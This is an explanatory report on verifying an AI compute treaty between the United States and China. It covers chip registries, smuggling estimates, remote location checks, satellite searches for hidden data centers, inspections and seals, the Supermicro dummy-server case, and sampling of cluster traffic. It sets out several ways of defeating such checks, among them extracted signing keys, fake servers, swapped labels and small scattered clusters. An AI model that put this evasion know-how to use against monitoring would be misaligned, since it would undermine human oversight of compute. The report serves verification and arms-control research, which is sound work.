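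Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many a verifier could trace with public information. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China, without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit is high, since a million H100s working together at a third of their rated speed would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour. The accounts also have to be very accurate, because a 1% error in the worldwide total is 202,000 chips.

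Epoch AI has located the facilities for only 15% of the chips, or about three million. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find candidate sites through news reports, satellite images and earlier research, then study permits and company disclosures. They looked only for large data centers, so a government with legal powers to demand records should be able to locate many more.

Developers often use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. If a declaration covered only chips the developer owned, either company could truthfully report almost none. If it covered chips the developer controls, the same chips would appear again in the cloud company's declaration, and the verifier would have to match the two lists to avoid double counting. The registry should list physical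 chips by model, because H100-equivalents depend on the precision used in the conversion. Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, so a chip that is relatively better at another precision counts for less on that scale.

### Chips that leave the records

US export controls give some idea of how well chip tracking works against people determined to evade it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved many there. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organization C4ADS, traces the routes using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings. It covers purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership structure behind a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

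Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first collected indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, half of them in one case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. It discounted this number for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up, assuming that roughly a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's gray market by the volume each one handles, which gave a median of 700,000. These vendors are fairly easy to find because they need customers and selling the chips is legal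 in China. The combined figure gives more weight to the first method, because it rests on cases with specific quantities.

Other published estimates are of similar size. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model for its gray-market estimate, so the three could share the same mistakes. Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the evidence isn't enough to tell whether the true rate is 10% or 80%. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also leaves out chips abroad that Chinese companies rent over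 the internet, which US rules generally permit.

Published models can reveal chips that a buyer left out of its records. DePue's analysis of model weights, published by Unemployment Labs, included a direct test as well as the statistical matching. Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that he recreated 445 complete rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting weights, bit for bit, on a B300, a Blackwell-generation chip, and that an H100 did not give the same result. If DeepSeek filed a registry that listed no Blackwells, a verifier could ask whose chips had produced those weights.

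### Checking a chip's location remotely

Smuggling would be harder if chips regularly reported their location. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometers away. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer, because the operator can't make the signal arrive sooner.

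Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the weak point. Anyone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer at the approved site, and that computer would pass the location check in place of a chip on another continent. They think newly made chips would need better protection against tampering before a verifier could rely on the method. As an alternative that needs no new technology, they suggest sending inspectors to count the chips and install security cameras that would show any being removed. The remote method has an advantage for a secretive state, because it needs no inspectors on site and can reveal only a chip's general location.

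On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the US export-control agency. Nvidia left out details including a start date, the chip models covered and the consequences of refusing, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, which includes chips from other manufacturers.

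Voltgrid News also cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait. Timing also can't show who is using a chip, so it would miss a Chinese customer renting one remotely. Nvidia says that only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support the signed reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on, which would leave out the H100s and other Hopper chips that make up much of the existing stock. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia will also send people to check chips after delivery.

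A chip has to be running to report its location, so location reports can't confirm that 99,000 chips are in sealed storage. They work better for chips that a party has kept in use, because a verifier with the full list of serial numbers can ask about any chip that stops reporting. Somebody has to keep that list. The Institute for Progress recommends that the export-control agency keep track of sales of US chips. When Nvidia made its announcement, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips.

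### Searching for undeclared data centers

Chips missing from every record still need power and cooling, which may reveal the building they are in. The largest AI data centers are easy to spot. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest by power that Epoch AI tracks, at 1,037 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, since analysts can't rely only on permits and company publications.

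A cheater would build something much smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below that. The main clue is the cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers that operators install at 10 megawatts, although the building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Smaller clusters can use the same cooling equipment as neighboring buildings.

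| Hidden facility | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at full rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 12 days |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 4 months |

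A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container and could exceed the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues within a year, even at half speed. Satellites are much better suited to checking looser rules. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s running at a third of its rated speed would need almost ten years to reach that threshold. That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If compute needs fall threefold each year, work that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,000 in a little over two years. A facility of that size looks like a supermarket from above.

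Electricity records have similar limits. AI data centers draw power at a steady rate day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but so do smelters, paper mills, cold-storage warehouses and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for investigators to check one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses have loads of that size. Combining electricity records with overhead images helps, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use far more electricity than an ordinary building would.

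All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the facility. A government could generate its own power, refuse permission for surveillance flights and put the chips underground. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of underground cooling equipment, but only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspected site but not search a whole country. Intercepting network traffic would also help little, because the heavy communication in a training run stays inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten say that a verifier can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to hide. At a third of rated speed, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year, so a determined state might be able to exceed even the looser limits.

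The 10-megawatt detection limit rests on one analysis, of an image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The true limit could therefore be anywhere between about 3 and 10 megawatts, and intelligence agencies may do better than published research. Concealment is the least studied part of the problem, and estimates of it are very uncertain.

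Hidden chips also don't need to be in one place. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading a training run across several sites. Ten hidden sites of 5,000 chips each could together do the work of a much larger one, and each would be smaller than the size satellites reliably detect.

### How much could stay hidden

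Plan A estimates that these methods would let the two governments trace 98.5% of existing chips, so either side might hide the other 1.5%, according to Astral Codex Ten. That would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. In principle, that many H100s running at a third of their rated speed could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in four months, so Plan A can't rule out secret training of a large model. It argues that a secret project would be too slow to matter. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a government using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

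The 98.5% is much higher than the 78% of chips that Epoch AI has matched to owners, partly because the two governments could demand customer records that Epoch AI can't see. Rodriguez and Cox add that about 99% of relevant compute sits in large data centers that a state could declare. Still, Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips smuggled into China by 2025 make up about 3% of the world's compute, twice the share that Plan A expects to go missing. Both figures could be right if Beijing can find the smuggled chips on its territory and chooses to declare them. Those chips will also be a smaller share of the world's compute by 2029, when the scenario's deal begins, because the total will be much larger. But Plan A is supposed to work even if China cheats, and smuggled chips are the obvious ones to leave out, since their sellers' records show them going somewhere else.

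*Additional research for Plan A* also reports substantial uncertainty about the estimate. It calls its model of covert projects a best guess, on which many team members had different intuitions. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the measures against cheating as "pretty far-out" and compares the plan's picture of cooperating world leaders to a fairy tale. That is a fair doubt about the politics, but it doesn't affect whether the 1.5% estimate is right.

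A more damaging criticism is that a cheater might be able to do a lot with 1.5%. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that because the plan leaves researchers free to share ideas, they would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Defenders replied that the plan makes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that most such progress needs a lot of compute anyway. The same reader wanted to restrict publication and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that both governments would then know about any breakthrough and could each run it in secret on hidden chips.

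Ordinary computers are a smaller worry for now. Plan A's rules cover specialized AI chips, and it estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander points out that China could hardly recruit that many in secret. The plan treats growth in consumer hardware as a risk, and suggests capping production or redesigning the chips if output heads toward twice its current level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at present rates. Alexander expects better chips and algorithms to eventually make any chip count ineffective. He argues that this kind of deal becomes impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

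## Inspecting sites and confirming that surrendered chips are out of use

Once a verifier trusts the list of declared chips, the declaring party can start to give some of them up. It can switch them off in place, remove the network that links the racks, move them to a monitored facility, or destroy them. Only destruction is permanent, so with the other methods the verifier needs to know how quickly the party could put the chips back to work and whether anyone would notice in time.

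Ten thousand H100s running at a third of their rated speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in three and a half days. So an inspector who visited once a month could find every chip switched off each time and still miss a whole training run.

| Method | What the inspector does | Likely time to undo it | Checks that must continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-off in place | Tests a sample of chips, watches staff cut the power, seals breakers and doors | Hours | Live cameras, power meters, seals, frequent visits |
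| Removing the network between racks | Confirms that switches and cables are gone, seals the empty ports | Days, with spare equipment | Seals, visits, and monitoring of whatever the chips still run |
| Transfer to a monitored facility | Checks the chips before loading and after arrival, follows the shipment | Hours to weeks, depending on who controls the building | Cameras, seals and inspectors at the new site |
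| Destruction | Tests the chips, watches staff shred them, signs a certificate | As long as it takes to obtain new chips | None for those chips |

### Switching chips off

Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires an operator to switch off a site's chips if the treaty's technical body can't tell whether they are doing forbidden work. Inspectors or approved devices must then continually confirm that the chips stay off.

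The inspector should first test a random sample of the chips, as in a registry check, while they still have power. The inspector then watches staff cut the power and seals the circuit breakers and the doors of the hall. The inspector also needs a meter on the cables entering the hall, because the electricity company's meter would miss power from the backup generators. Restarting a single eight-chip server would add about 12 kilowatts, which a meter on those cables can detect.

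This method is quick and leaves the chips with their owner, but the owner could lose most of the chips' value. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the ideal version of the tamper-resistant hardware needed for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take months. Scher and colleagues also note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so an owner who waited for the ideal version could be left with nearly obsolete chips.

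### Removing the network

In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. Inference needs much less communication, at least with the algorithms of 2025, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could in effect limit chips to running existing models. Article VII of the draft would let the technical body impose such limits. A typical H100 server can exchange 3,200 gigabits per second with the rest of its cluster, while the draft treats separate machines as one cluster if their connection exceeds 25 gigabits per second.

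An inspector can easily see that the switches and cables are gone, but the party can buy replacements. Removing them also leaves the links inside each server intact. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, a single rack joins 72 Blackwell chips with the combined speed of roughly 180 H100s, which at full speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months. Researchers are also finding ways to train models over slower connections, and the draft would restrict that research partly to protect its verification methods. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart acknowledges that such indirect methods are hard to make robust against a determined cheater.

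Removing the network is only a partial surrender, because the chips can still run models and the verifier still has to check what they are doing. Under the draft, they would also remain subject to monitoring, because it counts chips in the same place as a cluster whether or not a network connects them. Removing the network works better when combined with cutting the power, since a party that had to rebuild the network as well as restore the power would need days rather than hours to use the chips again.

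### Moving chips to a monitored facility

Chips can remain useful after a transfer. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are if they can accommodate the monitoring, while owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips into a manageable number of shared facilities.

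Chips are hardest to monitor in transit. Article V requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international, and the technical body must approve it before the chips leave. Inspectors can observe the move, and the body can demand a record of everyone who had custody. For a transfer abroad, both states must also agree with the body on the route and handover. In an emergency, such as a fire or flood, a party can move chips first and report it as soon as practicable. Because a party could also use this exception to hide chips, inspectors should test the chips again at the destination.

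A transfer binds a party less firmly if the chips stay in a monitored facility on its own territory, because its police could expel the inspectors and seize the facility in an afternoon. Article XV tries to prevent a state from taking its chips back by formally withdrawing from the treaty. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, and during that time it must either move its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad to approved control or make them permanently inoperable.

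Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties, and that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions. They mention stronger guarantees that they chose not to include, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, or placing important hardware in third countries that could confiscate it.

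### Destroying chips

Article V forbids parties to destroy chips without oversight. Otherwise a party could hide chips and claim to have shredded them, and inspectors would struggle to check the claim, as they did after Iraq destroyed weapons with no outsiders watching. The draft requires an approved method and a destruction certificate, and prohibits salvaging or reselling parts without permission. It leaves the choice of methods to an annex.

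A false destruction certificate would be very useful to a cheater, because chip accounting subtracts destroyed chips from the total. If a party shredded 1,000 convincing fakes in front of an inspector, it would have 1,000 real chips that nobody was looking for, and the inspector could never retest the fakes. The inspector should therefore probably test every server before it is shredded, rather than a random sample.

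Disarmament has precedents for witnessed destruction on a large scale. According to Scher and colleagues, states have declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. Scher and colleagues also considered destroying all AI chips, which would force a cheater to build a chip industry before training anything. They decided that this delay was not clearly worth the loss of the chips, because they think verifiers can track chips and monitor their use. The loss would be considerable, since 10,000 H100s cost about $300 million at 2025 prices.

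### Seals and cameras

A seal is a tag or loop with a unique pattern that is visibly damaged if somebody opens the door or breaker it secures. It lets inspectors rely on an earlier check, though it can't keep anyone out. If an inspector tests the servers in a rack in March and finds the seal intact in June, the inspector doesn't need to test them again.

The IAEA depends heavily on such equipment. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, over 1,400 surveillance cameras, and 400 radiation and other sensors. A large chip declaration would also need many seals. The developer in the earlier example, with 99,000 H100s in sealed storage, would have 12,375 eight-chip servers, or about 3,100 racks at four servers each. Sealing every rack would take more than an eighth as many seals as the IAEA uses worldwide. The verifier could seal the doors of the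 halls instead, but then one broken seal would force the inspector to recheck a whole hall.

Cameras and meters monitor a site between visits. The verifier has to control them, because an operator who controlled a camera could feed it old footage. The devices also need to send out data continuously, since a recording collected a month later would reveal a three-day training run long after it had finished. A failed camera is harder to interpret than a broken seal, because the inspected party may have disabled it or it may have broken on its own. In either case, an inspector has to go and look.

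The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 allowed less intrusive monitoring. For thirteen years, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of designated former missile production sites but not enter them. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile and in some cases X-ray it. Gate monitoring suits missiles better than chips, because an H100 fits in a backpack. Guards would have to search every bag to stop small thefts, although they could still make it hard to remove thousands of chips.

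### Notice, and the right to choose the room

Routine inspections follow a schedule and cover declared sites. They suit jobs such as replacing seals and servicing cameras, but the party has weeks to prepare for them. The verifier announces a short-notice inspection of a declared site a few hours or a day ahead. A challenge inspection can take place anywhere the verifier suspects a breach, including a site the party never declared.

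Scher and colleagues propose continuous verification at declared clusters, with inspectors on site at first. They suggest that a team should be able to reach each cluster within 12 hours from an airport with international flights. For suspected sites, Article X of their proposed treaty allows challenge inspections. A state presents credible information, the treaty's Executive Council approves an inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. Both the host and the requesting state must approve the team.

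A thousand H100s fill 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes in all, which one large truck could carry away within those 24 hours. The draft therefore allows officials to watch the site during that time and to search people and vehicles as they leave, but this helps only if the officials arrive before the servers are removed. The host may also have more than a day's warning, because if the state with suspicions first asks for an explanation under the draft's dispute procedure, the host has five days to provide one.

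A building emptied of its chips would still contain cooling equipment and power cabling for about a megawatt. Scher and colleagues point out that anyone inside a large data center can immediately tell what it is. The inspector would then have strong grounds for suspicion but no chips to count. Evidence of what the chips had been computing is easier to remove, because the operator can stop a job and erase its files in minutes.

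The challenge procedure's main weakness is that the Executive Council can approve an inspection only by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI chips, and either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft could fix the weakness by letting either country's request trigger an inspection of the other.

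The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. In a country with 1,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, 20 visits would cover 2% of them a year. Inspectors can therefore use challenge inspections only to follow up tips and intelligence about particular buildings, not to search the whole country.

Inspectors should be able to choose which rooms and racks to examine. Suppose a site has 40 halls and the operator has filled one with fakes. If the operator plans the tour, they can leave that hall out, and random tests in the other 39 won't detect the fakes. If the inspector picks four halls at random on arrival, each visit has a 10% chance of including the bad hall, and twelve monthly visits have a 72% chance of including it at least once. This assumes the operator can't move the fakes between visits, which is another reason to seal the halls.

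Hosts will resist unlimited access. The usual compromise is managed access, in which the host can cover equipment, turn off screens or limit the inspector to a few randomly chosen racks, as long as the inspector can still answer the question that prompted the visit. The draft has several rules of this kind. Inspectors can't take storage devices or data away from a training site, and after a challenge inspection they may report only what is relevant to the treaty. Military and intelligence sites could rely more on automated monitoring and let in fewer foreigners. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states might see such exceptions as unfair.

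Managed access is easiest for chips that a party has surrendered. Nothing is running on them, and the operator can remove the drives before the inspector arrives. The inspector then learns little beyond the number, type and location of the chips, which the party must declare anyway.

### The dummy servers

Restrictions on access can also hide fraud. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers that contained advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. It then had a shipping firm repack servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

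Supermicro's compliance team wanted to check that the buyer still had the servers. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers, which were nonworking physical replicas, at a warehouse the buyer had rented. The Justice Department says they used thousands of dummies during the scheme. Some of the same dummies were in a warehouse again when the US Commerce Department came to inspect. Before that visit, surveillance cameras filmed one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, and another broker allegedly using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and moving them onto the dummies and their boxes.

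*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates the Commerce inspection to December 2025 and also describes alleged deception around Supermicro's own audits. When the company's compliance team put shipments on hold, two of the defendants allegedly worked to lift the holds. One of them, Ruei-Tsang Chang, allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with the buyer's executives to manage access, and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

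Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reported that month in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw had pleaded not guilty and that Chang had not appeared in court. Prosecutors' claims about Liaw and Chang are still allegations. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

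The hair dryer makes sense only if the defendants expected inspectors to rely on labels. An inspector who plugged in servers from a few randomly chosen boxes would have found that none of them worked. Inspectors could also have checked the false leases by asking a real landlord or electricity company whether the buyer had the space and power it claimed. Storage helped hide the scheme because nobody expects a boxed server to be running. Nobody would expect chips declared switched off to be running either, so the inspector needs to test them before sealing them in.

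Labels can also mislead inspectors about real chips. In a separate case in Texas, the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes an allegation that workers replaced Nvidia's labels on genuine chips with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". A verifier searching for undeclared chips by brand could miss them.

### Who does the inspecting

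The Commerce Department's visit to the warehouse was an end-use check, in which US officials confirm that a foreign buyer is who it claimed to be and still has the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives a total of 1,840 checks in 73 countries, covering every kind of controlled export, not only chips. All but 54 took place after shipment, and export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88%.

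Axios (2025) reported in June 2025 that the bureau had only 12 of these officers overseas and wanted 30. Twelve officers doing 88% of the checks would average about 135 each, or more than one every two working days, along with their other duties. The bureau has grown since. Kessler (2026), who heads it, told Congress in July that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for money to raise the number to 65. These 25 may not be the same category of staff as the 12 reported earlier. He described his enforcement staff as overburdened.

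A shortage of specialists also affects the quality of the checks. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found in a study of firearms exports that the bureau used staff from another trade agency for some checks, without guidance to ensure that they were qualified and impartial. Officials who can confirm a delivery of rifles may not be able to tell a working AI server from a replica.

An AI treaty would need far more inspectors than the US export-control system has. Scher and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Placing two at each of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts would take 670 to 2,650 inspectors, or about twice as many if the United States and China each sent their own. Covering night shifts, holidays, or smaller facilities would take more. Sealed, powered-off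 chips would need fewer inspectors, and destroyed chips would need none.

### Assurance and espionage

Governments limit inspections because foreign inspectors may also be spies. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The defense publication War on the Rocks notes that neither number came from a technical expert, and that each reflected how much uncertainty its government was willing to accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

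Scher and colleagues give no technical derivation for the draft treaty's cap of 20 challenge inspections. Negotiators would probably bargain over it, as their predecessors did over three and seven.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. This conflict between verification and security is sharpest when a state can't learn enough from outside and has to enter buildings where permitted and forbidden work go on together. An article in War on the Rocks applies the argument to AI. A monitor checking a working data center could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its compute, which facilities support national security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its training.

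Inspecting surrendered chips avoids much of this difficulty, because a hall of switched-off chips contains no permitted work to spy on. But the verifier still learns where the chips are, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating them makes them easier to disable. As a last resort, Article XII would permit military action against a party that was trying to build superintelligence. A government that expected a confrontation might therefore see the register of sites as a list of targets, with good reason. Destroying the chips would remove this risk.

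Supporters of verification reply that monitoring equipment can release only the compliance result. A device might record a site's activity, check it against an agreed rule and report just "within the limit" or "over the limit". Vaynman emphasizes that states need to be able to demonstrate control over the information they collect. War on the Rocks makes this a requirement called filterability, under which the inspected state must be able to confirm for itself what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed.

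For switched-off chips, such a device could be fairly simple. It would compare a hall's power use with a fixed limit and send an alarm if the use exceeded it. The design needn't be secret, so the host could inspect it. The host would also need assurance that the box contained no hidden microphone or transmitter, and the verifier would need assurance that the host hadn't tampered with it. The two sides could build the devices together and each take apart a random sample. Working chips are much harder to monitor because the device would need access to the computation itself. According to War on the Rocks, it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring of frontier compute can separate the compliance result from the secrets when a hostile state is trying to defeat the monitoring.

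Even a yes-or-no report can reveal more than its designers intended. War on the Rocks warns that a series of such reports could show the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. A rival could also store the reports and study them later with better AI. If the chips were idle, the reports would be identical every day and reveal little, but the owner would lose all the income from them. Most owners would rather keep their chips running, which means accepting closer monitoring of what the chips do.

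## Checking that working chips are not used for forbidden training

The operator writes the job log for chips that stay in use, and could hide a training run by leaving it out or entering it as permitted work. A hash commitment would only preserve the false record. The chips' own activity counters are no more reliable. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress these counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log.

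Baker and colleagues distinguish between declared and undeclared uses. Inside a known data center, this means checking both that the chips did the declared work and that they did no other work. An operator could truthfully describe 90% of a month's computing and use the rest for a forbidden run. To check the declared work, Baker and colleagues would rerun random parts of it on hardware that the verifier trusts. To look for other work, the verifier would compare the declared total with evidence from devices outside the operator's control, such as power sensors and taps on the network cables.

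### Following one request through the checks

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the fullest design for this check between rival states. Devices record all traffic as it happens, and the verifier later examines a small random part of it. The steps for a single chatbot request are as follows.

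1. The request reaches a pod, a group of up to a few hundred chips, through an optical cable. A splitter sends a copy of the light to a network tap, which reduces each slice of passing data to a hash. The tap does the same with the answer on its way out.
2. Only the hashes leave the building. The operator receives an identical copy and recomputes them, to confirm that the verifier's device isn't sending out anything else. The operator also keeps the original data and a manifest that matches hashes to jobs.
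3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice down a one-way cable into a sealed room inside the operator's data center.
4. The operator supplies the original data for those hashes to the room, with the weights and settings needed to repeat the work. If the data are missing or don't produce the recorded hashes, the operator has failed the check.
5. At least three computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each rerun the calculation and compare the result with the recorded answer. They also check that the work was allowed, for instance that the model is on an approved list.
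6. The three computers compare their conclusions. If they agree, the room releases a short verdict to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes a cryptographic way of checking model outputs, warns that proving a rerun is correct doesn't show that the original run took place. In Cankaya's design, the verifier already holds hashes from the time of the original run, so the operator can't invent a different history later.

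Neither side has to trust the other's chips. According to Cankaya, researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Here, both sides need to inspect only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, which contain no computing logic. The verifier can even use fast AI chips that it doesn't trust for the reruns, as long as they never receive the operator's claimed answer, which a sabotaged chip could copy.

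Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues specify the tap in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). They add a gateway that removes messages hidden in the traffic's timing or addressing information, where hashes can't detect them. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### What a clean sample shows

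The sampling rule for chip registries also works for traffic, and the total number of requests hardly matters. After 300 clean checks, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the traffic is forbidden, and 10,000 clean checks lower the limit to about 0.03%. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day, so 10,000 checks would cover one request in 1.7 million.

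The acceptable limit depends on what a cheater could do below it. If forbidden work takes the same share of the computing as of the traffic, 1% of that fleet is 2,000 chips. That many H100s, running at a third of their rated speed, would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days. At 0.03%, the cheater has 60 chips and needs more than a year and a half. Repeated checks also make cheating harder to hide. With 10,000 checks a day, an operator cheating at a steady 0.03% has a 5% chance of escaping detection on the first day, but only about one chance in 8,000 of escaping for three days.

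As with a registry, the calculation assumes that the operator can't predict which items will be sampled and that a check always recognizes a violation. For traffic, the taps must also cover every route out of the pod. The limit applies to the number of requests, but a tiny share of requests could use a large share of the computing, so the verifier should sample large jobs more often.

Sampling also deters only a party that wants to keep its cheating secret, as Cankaya's design assumes. The risk of detection would not deter a state ready to break the agreement openly.

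### Getting the same answer twice

Reruns work only if an honest operator's results come out the same the second time. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That small difference can change one word of a model's answer and then every word after it. A verifier could accept near matches, but a cheater could use the tolerance to hide messages or extra work.

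Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reports a way to reproduce inference results exactly, even when the original run didn't use the settings that make chips repeatable but slow. The operator records what affects the rounding: the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and the number of requests processed together. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment during inference. With this information, a software emulator reproduced results bit for bit across several types of Nvidia chip. The demonstration used a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and Cankaya has not yet optimized the emulator for speed.

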